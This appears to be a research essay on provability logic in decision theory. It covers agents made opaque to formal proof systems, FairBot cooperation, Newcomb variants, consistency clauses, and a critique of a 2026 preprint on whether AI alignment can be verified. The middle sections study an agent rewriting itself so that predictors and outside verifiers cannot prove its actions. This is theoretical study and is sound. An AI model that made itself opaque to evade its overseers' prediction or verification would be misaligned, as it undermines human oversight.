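An agent with a finite diagonal step eventually acts, so PA proves its action, but the proof that traces its run is much too long for the agent to find in its own search. A predictor with more computing power can run a copy of the agent to see what it does, without searching for a proof. If the agent takes four months to decide, a predictor whose computer is ten times faster has the answer in about two weeks.

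The agent could try to include this predictor in its diagonal step by simulating it and then doing something other than what it predicts. Nesov noted that this succeeds only if the agent knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power to work out its prediction in advance. The rule does succeed against a weaker predictor, but it doesn't necessarily make that predictor wrong. If the predictor outputs only what it has proved in a sound system, it will make no prediction.

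Stronger axioms can also take the place of computing power. Anyone who assumes that S is sound can follow Nesov's argument in a few minutes and conclude that the agent takes action 1, without running anything. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this advantage precise for ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). If ZFC has a short proof that a program stops within N steps and returns 1 or 2, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, and the other because PA can trace any finished run. This proof grows in length roughly with the number of digits in N, so it stays short even when the run is very long.

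### Agents that know their own search order

A program that goes through proofs in order of length has that order written in its code, so it can reason about which proofs it will find first. This kind of knowledge led the agent without a diagonal step to take the five-dollar bill instead of the ten. In a note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly what such an agent does. The agents in the note have an oracle, but their choices are easy to calculate.

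For each action, the calculation needs only the true payoff and the payoff the agent tries first. The agent always records one of these two, because if PA proved a false payoff for an action, it would prove every payoff for that action, including the one the agent tries first.

When there are two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action only if both of its numbers are higher than the first payoff the agent tries for the better action. In the earlier example, both numbers for the five-dollar bill were 5 and the agent tried 0 first for the ten, so it took the five. If it had tried 7 first, it would have taken the ten. PA can prove this, because the agent records 5 for the five and either 7 or 10 for the ten. This second agent is therefore transparent to PA and still chooses correctly.

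So an ordinary program that has the search order and the true payoffs can predict an agent that no ordinary program could run. With more than two actions, the same method takes a single pass through the list. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't choose a convenient number like 7, so the only approach guaranteed to work is to try the highest possible payoff first.

Benson-Tilsen took the result as slight evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge. He suggested studying logical uncertainty instead, which concerns how to reason about consequences one hasn't yet worked out, as any agent without an oracle has to do.

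### Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Being hard to predict is a disadvantage when other agents need to predict you. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

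Critch's main example is a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, shorter than k characters, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

When two FairBots meet, it seems that each should search in vain for a proof about the other until both run out of time and defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. In fact, the FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the argument goes roughly like this:

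1. Let C be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Their code guarantees that if C has a proof shorter than k characters, then C is true. S can prove this.
2. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence D that is equivalent to "if D has a short proof, then C", where "short" means well below k characters.
3. Suppose D has a short proof. S can check that proof, so S also proves that D has a short proof. Together these give a proof of C. If k is large enough, this proof is still shorter than k characters, so C is true by step 1.
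4. Step 3 has shown that if D has a short proof, then C. But that is what D says, so S has now proved D. The argument covers all large values of k at once, and applying it to one value only requires writing down that number.
5. So D does have a short proof, and by step 3 the FairBots cooperate.

The fourth step works because large numbers can be written with few digits. Even if k is 10^100, it has only 101 digits, whereas a proof that traced the FairBots' searches would be far too long. Barasz and colleagues had already found this kind of cooperation, often called Löbian, among agents that could search through proofs of any length. Critch showed that programs with limited searches can achieve it too.

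Cooperation based on proofs is also much less fragile than cooperation between copies. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself will defect if someone adds a comment to the other program's code. Critch proved that two quite different programs will cooperate if each is guaranteed to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that both search far enough and allow extra proof length for the other's code.

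Suppose FairBot plays an agent with a finite diagonal step that covers every proof FairBot can find. If one of those proofs showed that the agent cooperates, the agent would find it too and defect, and S would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and FairBot defects. The agent gets at most 1, while another FairBot in its place would have got 2. The agent could avoid this loss only if FairBot searched far enough beyond the agent's limit to find a proof that the agent cooperates.

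Nesov's answer to this kind of problem was that an agent can keep its action unprovable while leaving conditional statements about that action provable. For example, when identical copies of Slepnev's agent cooperate with each other, S proves that they act alike without proving what either will do.

In reply to a comment, Nesov suggested that this combination might be what it means to gain control over an event. The event would be unpredictable until we assume what the agent does, and predictable once we do. This doesn't help an agent facing FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. A proof of what would follow if the opponent cooperated isn't enough.

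### A powerful agent and a weak predictor

"Agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, and the extra power costs it nearly a million dollars. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether the second box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

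*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves this as a theorem. The agent has unlimited access to the theorems of PA and searches from the best payoff down. The predictor searches only ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and it fills the second box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. Since the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove what the predictor does. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both pays 1,000 and that taking only the second pays nothing, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof of all this, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

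The result changes if we swap the two methods, so that the predictor searches all the theorems of PA and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which is when the predictor fills the box. So the agent proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000, and takes one box. An ordinary program that halts cannot be opaque to PA, because PA can prove what it does in its finite run. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes one box and fills the box, and the agent gets the million.

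A commenter on the post suggested that the losing agent might be right to take both boxes, since PA doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But the commenter found it worrying that PA proves "taking one box pays nothing" and doesn't prove "taking one box pays 1,000,000". The agent would have looked more reasonable if it had proved both statements or neither.

The problem may also be unfair, because the agent's reward depends on how it reaches its decision. A weak predictor might follow a short argument for taking one box, but it can't follow a long simulation that ends in the same choice. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, includes one on whether the problem is fair.

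Nesov proposed using the diagonal step to keep the agent from proving too early what the predictor has done. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it fails. The agent runs its proof system for a small number of steps, M, and takes both boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor predicted one box. Such a proof would mean that the predictor had proved something false about the agent, so the agent can't find one within M steps if the predictor's system is sound. Nesov hoped that the agent could still prove "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one box", and decide on that basis soon enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning.

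Slepnev and Wei Dai, who first formulated updateless decision theory, doubted that this would work. Dai argued that if the predictor predicts one box, this can be proved by tracing the predictor's run, and an agent that searches far enough must find that proof. Nesov replied that the agent decides before its search gets that far. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov answered that he had only collected uses of a single trick and had not written a complete decision procedure. His post left open the problem of proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor expects it.

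## An agent that rewrites itself to become opaque

Slepnev's agent has the diagonal step in its code from the start. Nesov also asked whether an agent without it could decide to become opaque by rewriting itself. He reached the idea in two comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In the first, he thought the diagonal step had solved an old problem about counterfactuals, because it lets S produce a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. In the second, he found this less interesting than he had suspected, because we can get the same theories by replacing the agent with another program that is opaque to S, as long as a stronger system proves that the two programs act alike.

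### Replacing every copy of the agent

Suppose A is an ordinary agent facing Newcomb's problem, and S proves that A takes only the second box (action 1). S also proves spurious counterfactuals about taking both boxes (action 2), so we can't use S to find out how the payoff depends on A's action. We then replace A with A', a program that does the same thing but is opaque to S. S no longer refutes "A' takes action 2", and it proves a single payoff for each action.

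These payoffs are right only if we replace A with A' in both the predictor and the choice. S then proves that action 2 pays 1,000. If we replace A only in the choice, S still proves what A does, and so proves that the second box is full. It then proves that action 1 pays 1,000,000 and action 2 pays 1,001,000, which makes taking both boxes look better.

Both copies are easy to find when the world's code calls them by name. But a predictor might contain a version of the agent in another programming language, or a different program that always gives the same output. Slepnev wrote in the same discussion that nobody knew how to "factor" one program by another, that is, find everything in the world that correlates with the agent. Nesov saw that this search defeats the purpose of the replacement, because anyone who can find all the copies has already worked out how the world depends on the agent.

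He therefore suggested that the agent could replace itself. Every copy of A runs A's code, so if that code leads A to rewrite itself as A', the copy inside the predictor does the same, and nobody has to find that copy. Nesov called this "formalization of free will by an act of then-mysterious free will", with a question mark after it. The rewriting would give the agent a precisely defined property that might count as free will, but the agent would have to decide to rewrite itself before it had that property.

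Nesov thought an agent could do this, but he doubted that a modeller who couldn't change the agent could get the same result. A modeller can add a line to her own copy of the agent's code, but this doesn't change the predictor's copy, so she has to search for copies again.

An agent that rewrites itself affects only the programs that run its code. Suppose the predictor instead searches the short proofs of a stronger system and finds a proof that A' takes action 1. S can trace this finite search, so it proves the second box is full. The payoff for taking both boxes is then 1,001,000 again.

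### A clause about consistency

The rewriting is easy. Suppose there are two actions and S proves that A takes action 1. The rewritten agent, A', first asks a provability oracle whether S proves "0 = 1". If not, A' does what A does; otherwise, it takes the other action.

S can prove from this code that A' takes action 1 if S is consistent and action 2 if it is not. A sound S therefore can't settle what A' does:

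1. If S proved "A' takes action 1", it would also prove Con(S). By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S does not prove Con(S).
2. If S proved "A' takes action 2", it would also prove that S is inconsistent. This is false, and a sound S proves nothing false.
3. A' takes exactly one of the two actions, so a proof that it does not take one would also be a proof that it takes the other. S has neither kind of proof, so A' is opaque to S.

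The stronger system S + Con(S) proves that A' and A act alike, because it rules out the only case in which they would differ.

As with the button program, the second step needs S to be sound, not just consistent. A clause that used the sentence from Rosser's 1936 proof instead of Con(S) would work for any consistent S.

The argument also assumes that S proves what A does. If the starting agent is already opaque, adding the clause can make it transparent. Suppose A' rewrites itself in the same way. The result, A'', does what A' does if S is consistent and the opposite if it is not. If S is consistent, A' takes A's action, and so does A''. If S is inconsistent, A' takes the opposite of A's action and A'' reverses that, so A'' again takes A's action. S can prove that A'' acts as A does in both cases, so A'' is transparent.

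With three possible actions, S would still prove that A' never takes the third. We could design A' to take the third action when S is consistent but S with Con(S) is not. S can't prove that this case doesn't hold, because if it did, S with Con(S) would prove its own consistency. The diagonal step handles any number of actions with a single rule.

The clause has the same weakness that Fallenstein found in Slepnev's agent. S proves that A' takes action 2 if and only if S is inconsistent, so the consequences S derives for action 2 are those of its own inconsistency. These can be wrong in a world whose payoffs depend on what S proves. The clause also doesn't improve the agent's choice. If A takes the five-dollar bill because of a spurious counterfactual, so does A'.

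### The clause without an oracle

An ordinary program can't check every proof in S, but it can check all those of up to n symbols and take action 1 if none ends in a contradiction. The statement that none does is a finite consistency statement, written Con_S(n). Unlike Con(S), Con_S(n) has a proof in S for every n, because a proof can trace the finite search. The agent is therefore opaque only to proofs too short to establish Con_S(n).

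One way to prove Con_S(n) is to list every string of up to n symbols and show that none is a proof of a contradiction. With an alphabet of ten symbols, the list would have more than 10^n entries. If there were no shorter proof, the agent would be very well hidden. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that any proof needs at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on S, and asked whether some fixed power of n would be enough. In *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements* (1986), Pudlák proved that a fixed power is enough for a wide class of systems, including PA and ZF.

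The argument for the lower bound is a finite version of Gödel's. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives it roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in S of at most n symbols".
2. Suppose G had such a proof. S could check it and so prove that G has a short proof, which contradicts G. S would then have a proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols, where m is roughly a fixed power of n.
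3. S is consistent, so G has no such proof. This means that G is true and any proof of it has more than n symbols.
4. S can carry out the reasoning in step 2 very briefly, so it has a very short proof of "if Con_S(m), then G".
5. A proof of Con_S(m) would therefore give a proof of G that is only slightly longer. So the proof of Con_S(m) must itself have nearly n symbols, and n is roughly a fixed root of m.

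The upper bound holds because S can avoid checking the strings one by one. S can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, and a proof of n symbols can't contain more complex ones. S then proves that its axioms up to that complexity are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. So every line in a proof of up to n symbols is true, and none can be "0 = 1". The length of this argument grows only as a fixed power of n.

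The agent's search therefore takes far longer than writing out a proof of what it will do. The known bounds on the length of the shortest proof of Con_S(n) are closest in a logic where a proof can name an object after showing that it exists. There, the proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols, and at most about n if S has finitely many axioms. If n is a million, and we ignore constant factors, the proof has between 2,500 and a million symbols, while the agent has to search more than 10^1,000,000 strings. An observer who knows Pudlák's construction could write out the proof long before the agent acted.

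The finite diagonal step makes better use of the same search than the consistency clause does. It rules out every proof of the agent's action up to the search limit, while the consistency clause is only guaranteed to rule out proofs of up to about n^ε symbols.

An observer who accepts Con(S) can prove Con_S(n) very briefly. Con(S) covers proofs of every length, so the observer only has to fill in the number n, and the length of the proof grows with the number of digits in n. Pudlák also shows that S has an equally short proof of "S proves Con_S(n)". The proof considers two cases: either S is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and can prove Con_S(n) by checking every proof of up to n symbols. So an agent with time only for short proofs could prove "S proves that I take action 1" without being able to prove "I take action 1". By Löb's theorem, S can't in general prove that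 the first statement implies the second.

The agent might hide better if it looked for contradictions in a stronger system T instead. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) conjectures that if T proves Con(S), then the proofs of Con_T(n) in S grow faster than any fixed power of n. He expects this to be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The agent would also have to choose T carefully. In unpublished work, Pavel Hrubeš showed that some true sentences that S can't prove can be added to S as axioms while S keeps fairly short proofs of the finite consistency statements for the enlarged system. Whichever T the agent chooses, an observer who accepts Con(T) can still predict the agent with a very short proof.

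### The choice to become opaque

Suppose A is an ordinary program that considers whether to adopt the consistency clause and then adopts it. S can trace A's run up to that point, so S proves that A adopts the clause, and only A's later actions are opaque to S.

This is a problem for the idea that opacity explains free will. If a choice has to be opaque to be free, then A's later opacity comes from an unfree choice. Otherwise, something other than opacity can make a choice free. Nesov seems to concede this, since he called the act mysterious.

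One could reply that an agent can be free without having freely chosen to become free. Children don't freely choose to become capable of free choice, and few people conclude that adults are not free. So opacity might help make an agent's later choices free even if its choice to become opaque was not. This is a fair answer to the point about origins, but it doesn't explain what the clause contributes. A' takes A's action for A's reasons, after a check that never finds anything. If A's action was not free, it is hard to see how the check could make it free.

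One could also argue that the transparent choice was already free. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, observes that philosophers have mostly discussed unhappy cases of predicting one's own actions, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. She instead considers happy cases, in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. The situation of an agent that has strong reason to adopt the clause, and can prove that it will, is similar to these happy cases, and the prediction doesn't obviously make its choice less free. If the transparent choice is free, opacity isn't necessary for free will.

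Nesov's later remarks suggest a better reply. In another LessWrong discussion, he connected the diagonal step with what he called "free will-as-incompleteness". The agent's formal system, S, doesn't settle its action, but the agent should be able to learn what it did and add this to S. The larger system doesn't settle the agent's next decision either, so the agent is opaque at every decision, relative to what it knows at the time.

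Under the consistency clause, S proves that "A' takes action 1" is equivalent to Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. So once A' has taken action 1, observed that it did, and added "A' took action 1" to S, the enlarged system proves Con(S), which S could not prove. But the enlarged system would also settle any later decision that used the same clause. To remain opaque, the agent needs a new clause about the consistency of the enlarged system, and another after the next decision.

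Another participant objected that this would not exempt the agent from Gödel's theorems, which apply to any system whose theorems a program could list. The participant also saw no reason to expect it to produce anything much stronger than existing axioms. Nesov agreed that a stronger system could anticipate all of the agent's decisions from the start. But an agent that must not know its next action can't use such a system, and it still needs to know its past actions to plan. Adding each action after the agent takes it meets both needs.

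If an agent has this design from the start, its first decision is already opaque, so it never makes a transparent choice to become opaque. But then its programmer made it opaque, whereas in Nesov's proposal the agent does this for itself. If an ordinary agent rewrites itself to have this design, S can still prove that it makes this change.

### A thermostat with the same clause

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off otherwise. S can prove what it does at any given temperature. We then add an oracle and the consistency clause, so the thermostat works normally if S is consistent and does the opposite otherwise. S can no longer prove whether it turns the heating on at 15 degrees. The thermostat is now as opaque as A', but it is no freer than before, because it still responds to the same single number in the same way and cannot consider reasons. A real thermostat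 could use the version without an oracle, with n small enough for the search to finish in time to control the heating.

Someone who thinks opacity matters can accept all this and say that opacity is only one part of free will. Nesov was interested in agents that choose by working out the consequences of their actions. For some of these agents, opacity keeps spurious counterfactuals out of the comparison between actions. The thermostat doesn't compare actions, so opacity doesn't help it.

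This reply needs more than the account of control that Nesov suggested, on which we can predict a controlled event only by assuming what the agent does. The thermostat with the clause controls the room's temperature in this sense. That is reasonable for a theory of control, since thermostats are made to control temperature, but it shows that this kind of control isn't enough for free will. The later account of an agent whose system grows does exclude the thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't learn what it has done or use that knowledge to plan.

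But a transparent agent can also compare consequences, learn from its actions and plan. One of the agents in Fallenstein's tutorial chooses correctly between payoffs of 10 and 5 even though PA proves which action it takes. So the features that separate an agent from a thermostat don't require opacity, although some agents need it to avoid being misled by proofs about themselves. Slepnev's agent is one, and its diagonal step protects the comparison it uses to choose. The consistency clause in A' has no such role, because A's code alone determines the choice, as the temperature rule does in the thermostat.

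## An outsider who tries to confirm the opacity

Suppose Slepnev's agent, A, publishes its source code and claims to be opaque to S. Opacity is a mathematical fact about the code, so an outsider has all the information she needs to check the claim, but she can't confirm it in S. S would have to prove "S does not prove that A takes action 1", and a consistent S never proves that it leaves a statement unproved, since that would amount to proving Con(S). It can't even prove that it doesn't prove "2 + 2 = 5". To confirm the claim, the outsider therefore has to assume something that S does not prove.

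### How much she has to assume

Slepnev's own argument assumes that S is sound. That is a strong assumption, and for a system like PA no single statement of arithmetic can express it. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, readers worked out how much less would do. The answer depends on the order in which the diagonal step checks the actions. Let a be the action that A checks first, and b the one it checks next. For a, the argument goes like this:

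1. Suppose S proves "A does not take a".
2. S can check that proof, so S also proves "S proves that A does not take a".
3. S proves from A's code that if there is such a proof, A takes a.
4. So S proves "A takes a", which contradicts step 1, and S is inconsistent.

Anyone who accepts Con(S) can therefore conclude that S does not rule out a. The commenter who found this argument expected it to carry over to b. Another commenter tried to extend it and could only get a weaker result:

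1. Suppose S proves "A does not take b".
2. S can prove that this proof exists, and that A would therefore take b unless the check on a had already succeeded.
3. So S proves that the check on a succeeds, which means that S proves "S proves that A does not take a".
4. S can carry out the earlier argument about a, so S proves "S is inconsistent".
5. S plus the axiom Con(S) is then inconsistent.

Step 4 does not show that S is inconsistent, because a consistent system can prove something false about itself. To rule out a proof of "A does not take b", the outsider has to assume that S + Con(S) is consistent. This assumption is stronger than Con(S), since S + Con(S) cannot prove its own consistency. If she assumes it, and A has only two actions, she can conclude that A is opaque to S, because S rules out neither action.

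A third action requires one more level, by the same reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) describes the sequence of systems involved. It starts with PA, and each later system adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. For an agent that reasons in PA, the outsider needs the consistency of PA for the first action it checks, the consistency of the next system for the second, and so on. The union of all these systems proves that the agent is opaque to PA, whatever finite number of actions it has.

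Most people who trust PA won't mind the extra levels. They trust it because they think its axioms are true, and if the axioms are true, so are Con(PA) and every later statement in the sequence. The levels matter more to someone whose only evidence for a system is that nobody has found a contradiction in it.

### A consistent system that is wrong about the agent

Let W be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The lecture notes *Computability theory* use this system to show that a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, so is W, even though W proves "W is inconsistent".

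Suppose A uses W as its proof system in Newcomb's problem and checks action 1 (taking only the second box) before action 2 (taking both).

1. W proves that W is inconsistent, and so proves "W proves that A does not take action 1".
2. W therefore proves that the check on action 1 succeeds and that A takes action 1. This means that W also proves "A does not take action 2".
3. W is in fact consistent, so it has no proof of "A does not take action 1", and that check fails.
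4. The check on action 2 finds the proof from step 2, so A takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

A has done what W proves it does not do. W is consistent, but an outsider who assumed only this and concluded that A is opaque to W would have been wrong.

The comments show that this happens whenever S is consistent but S + Con(S) is inconsistent. The table gives A's action in Newcomb's problem in every possible case.

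| | A checks action 1 first | A checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| S is inconsistent | takes action 1 | takes action 2 |
| S is consistent, but S + Con(S) is not | takes action 2 | takes action 1 |
| S + Con(S) is consistent | takes action 1 | takes action 1 |

A is opaque to S only in the bottom row. "A is opaque to S" is equivalent to "S + Con(S) is consistent", so the outsider can't confirm the opacity from a weaker assumption.

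### Artemov's objection

Artemov disputes the usual reading of the second incompleteness theorem, that a system like PA can't prove its own consistency. He accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but argues that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than the consistency of PA, because in some models it also covers objects beyond the ordinary numbers, and these never code a real proof. He instead represents consistency as an endless list of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. He then gives what he calls a selector proof of the whole list. It consists of a program that writes a PA proof of the nth statement for any n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds.

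If we accept selector proofs, we can confirm part of A's claim in S. We need a program that takes any n and writes out a proof in S that n does not code a proof of "A does not take a". The program first checks whether n codes such a proof. If it doesn't, the calculation proves the statement. If it does, S is inconsistent by the argument above, and the program can use the contradiction to prove any statement, including this one. S proves that the program always works.

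The method fails for b. From a proof of "A does not take b", the program would get only a proof that S is inconsistent, which is not itself a contradiction. A cleverer program wouldn't help, because if S could verify that it worked, S would prove "if S proves that S is inconsistent, then S is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem S would then prove its own inconsistency, and S + Con(S) would be inconsistent. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) likewise reports "a firm upper limit" on Artemov's programme, although it finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA whose consistency PA can prove in his sense.

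The program for a would also succeed if S were inconsistent, so its success gives the outsider no reason to trust S. Artemov replies to this kind of worry that an ordinary mathematical proof of a system's consistency gives us the reason to trust it, and that formalising the proof only shows which assumptions it uses. That seems fair, but the outsider is then still relying on her own reasoning and not on a theorem of S. Selector proofs also add no new theorems to PA, so an agent that consults PA behaves exactly as before.

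### Whether confirming the opacity reveals the action

In Newcomb's problem, the outsider can't confirm that A is opaque without also being able to work out what A does. To confirm it, she has to assume that S + Con(S) is consistent. Under that assumption both checks fail, so S proves only the correct payoffs and A takes action 1.

She may even be able to learn the action from a weaker assumption than she needs to confirm the opacity. If A checks action 2 first, it takes action 1 whenever S is consistent, as the right-hand column of the table shows. S + Con(S) therefore proves that A takes action 1. But S + Con(S) can't prove that A is opaque to S, because it would then prove its own consistency. Con(S) is likewise enough to predict the agent with the consistency clause, but not to show that it is opaque.

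An outsider's proof of "A takes action 1" would not make A take action 2, because A responds only to proofs in S and the outsider's proof is in a different system. Commenters on Slepnev's post pointed out that A responds only to proofs in S after one commenter thought that no sound system could prove "A takes action 1". That commenter reasoned that such a system would also prove "A does not take action 2", and that A would respond by taking action 2.

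For some claims, the outsider doesn't need to see the code. Suppose a program's owner says only that S can't settle whether the program will ever press a button. If the program did press it at some point, S could prove this from a trace of the run. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) proves this for PA. So if the owner is right, the program never presses the button. By the same reasoning, any claim that a program will at some time do X is false if S can't settle it.

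This can make opacity very hard to confirm. Consider a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Anyone who showed that PA can't settle whether this program stops would have proved the conjecture.

The shortcut doesn't work for claims about what a program does infinitely often. Imagine two programs that go through the proofs of S one by one:

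- The "until" program presses a button after each proof until it finds a contradiction, and then never presses it again.
- The "after" program doesn't press the button until it finds a contradiction, and then presses it after every proof.

If S is sound, then for each program it can't prove or disprove that the program presses the button infinitely often. Only the "until" program does, so an outsider who learned that S can't settle the question still wouldn't know the answer. Case and Ralston's paper gives many related examples in which two programs always give the same output but a system can't settle whether they do.

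The action of an agent with an oracle can also depend on searches that fail, so the shortcut doesn't cover every such agent. It is possible to build one whose opacity can be proved in a system that doesn't prove its action. Let T be S plus the statement that S + Con(S) is consistent. The agent takes action 2 if S is consistent and T is not, and otherwise takes action 1. T proves that this agent is opaque to S:

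1. If S proved that the agent takes action 2, S would prove its own consistency. T proves that S is consistent, so T rules this out.
2. If S proved that the agent takes action 1, then S + Con(S) would prove that T is consistent. T contains S + Con(S), so S + Con(S) would have proved its own consistency. T rules this out too.

But T doesn't prove which action the agent takes. T proves that S is consistent, so within T the action depends only on whether T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

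This separates the two kinds of knowledge for T, though hardly for a person. Someone who relies on T because she thinks its axioms are true will agree that T is consistent, and will conclude that the agent takes action 1. It is less clear whether there is an agent whose opacity people could confirm from assumptions they accept, but whose action they couldn't deduce from any assumptions they would accept. For comparison, if ZFC set theory is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and knowing this has not told mathematicians whether the hypothesis is true. But an agent couldn't use a provability oracle to act on whether the hypothesis is true, because the oracle determines only whether a system proves a statement.

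### One agent and all agents

So far the outsider has dealt with a single agent with a convenient design, but she might want a general procedure for determining whether any given program is transparent or opaque to S. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) shows that no procedure can decide provability in general, because it would solve the halting problem.

An outsider can still confirm that a program is transparent to S, because a search through the theorems of S will eventually find a proof of what the program does. If the program is opaque, the search never ends, and the outsider never learns that no proof exists.

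If S is sound, no other procedure can confirm every case of opacity and never confirm a false one. To see why, let a program's two actions be stopping and running forever, and suppose there were such a procedure. We could then take any program and, in parallel, run it, search for a proof in S that it never stops, and wait for the procedure to confirm that it is opaque. If the program stops, we see it stop. If it never stops, either S proves this, or S settles nothing about it and the procedure confirms that it is opaque. We would therefore always find out whether the program stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

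However strong a sound formal system the outsider adopts, some programs are opaque to S without her system proving that they are. A program can list the theorems of any formal system, so if hers proved every true statement of the form "this program is opaque to S", listing its theorems would be the procedure we have just ruled out.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly

Rice's theorem looks like a quicker way to reach this result. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) calls a property of programs extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. The theorem states that no procedure can decide an extensional property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it outputs 1 on input 0.

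Opacity isn't extensional. An empty loop and a program that searches a consistent S for a contradiction both run forever without output, so they compute the same function. But S can prove that the loop never stops and can't prove this about the search, so only the search is opaque to S.

For any program p and any sound system at least as strong as PA, Case and Ralston construct a program q that always gives the same output as p, although the system can't prove this. On input x, q spends x steps searching for a proof in the system that p and q always agree. If it finds one, it returns p's output plus 1. Otherwise, it returns p's output. If there were such a proof, q would find it for every large enough x and then disagree with p, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so there is no such proof, and q always returns p's output.

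This version works when p gives an output for infinitely many inputs. A variant that returns 0 after finding a proof covers every other p, but the paper shows that no method can pick a suitable q for every p. The program q is longer and slower than p only by small constant factors. A reader can easily see that the search never succeeds, so q isn't obfuscated. The claim that the system can't prove is about all inputs at once, but PA proves q's output on any single input where q finishes.

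A property that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to may or may not be decidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives two examples of properties that the theorem doesn't directly address, both about how a machine runs. One is whether the machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which anyone can find out by running it. The other is whether there is some input on which it never stops, which no procedure can decide for all machines. Opacity is also undecidable, but showing this takes a separate argument, such as the one from the halting problem.

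### A claimed limit on verifying systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue for a much broader limit on what an outsider can confirm. He asks whether there could be an "absolute verifier" that determines whether any given AI system is safe, and whether a verified system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He treats safety as an extensional property of programs, so Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for all of them. He notes that the theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. His results therefore don't directly concern opacity, but they do concern an outsider checking a program that changes its own code, as Nesov's agent does.

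In the part about rewriting, a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and what the new version computes may depend only on what the old one computed. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the program that never outputs anything must be unsafe both before and after rewriting. Gumbau Mezquita correctly proves from Rice's theorem that no procedure can then determine, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. He concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. On his account, a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

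The paper's own example contradicts this conclusion. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule removes all of the program's outputs except the one on input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because it also covers programs whose present safety we don't know. A program's status stays the same here exactly when the program was already unsafe, which no procedure can determine. The conclusion assumes that we already know whether the program is safe.

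The claim about lasting guarantees also fails. A counterexample uses the same definition of safety and a rule that depends on a program's output on input 0. If that output is at least 1, the next version adds 1 to all the program's outputs. If the output is 0, or there isn't one, the next version never outputs anything. This rule meets all the paper's conditions, since it turns the program that always returns 0 into an unsafe one. If the first program always returns 1, the next version always returns 2, the one after that always returns 3, and so on. The program never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

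For some rules, the paper's conclusion is correct. Suppose the next version gives the same outputs as the old program for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the old program returns 0, and gives no output from that input on. Even if the old program is known to be safe, the next version is safe only if the old one never returns 0, and no procedure can determine that for every safe program. So no method works for every rule, but a designer may be able to choose a rule that can be checked. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes this narrower view, treating such results as limits on a general procedure for open-ended conditions and accepting that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

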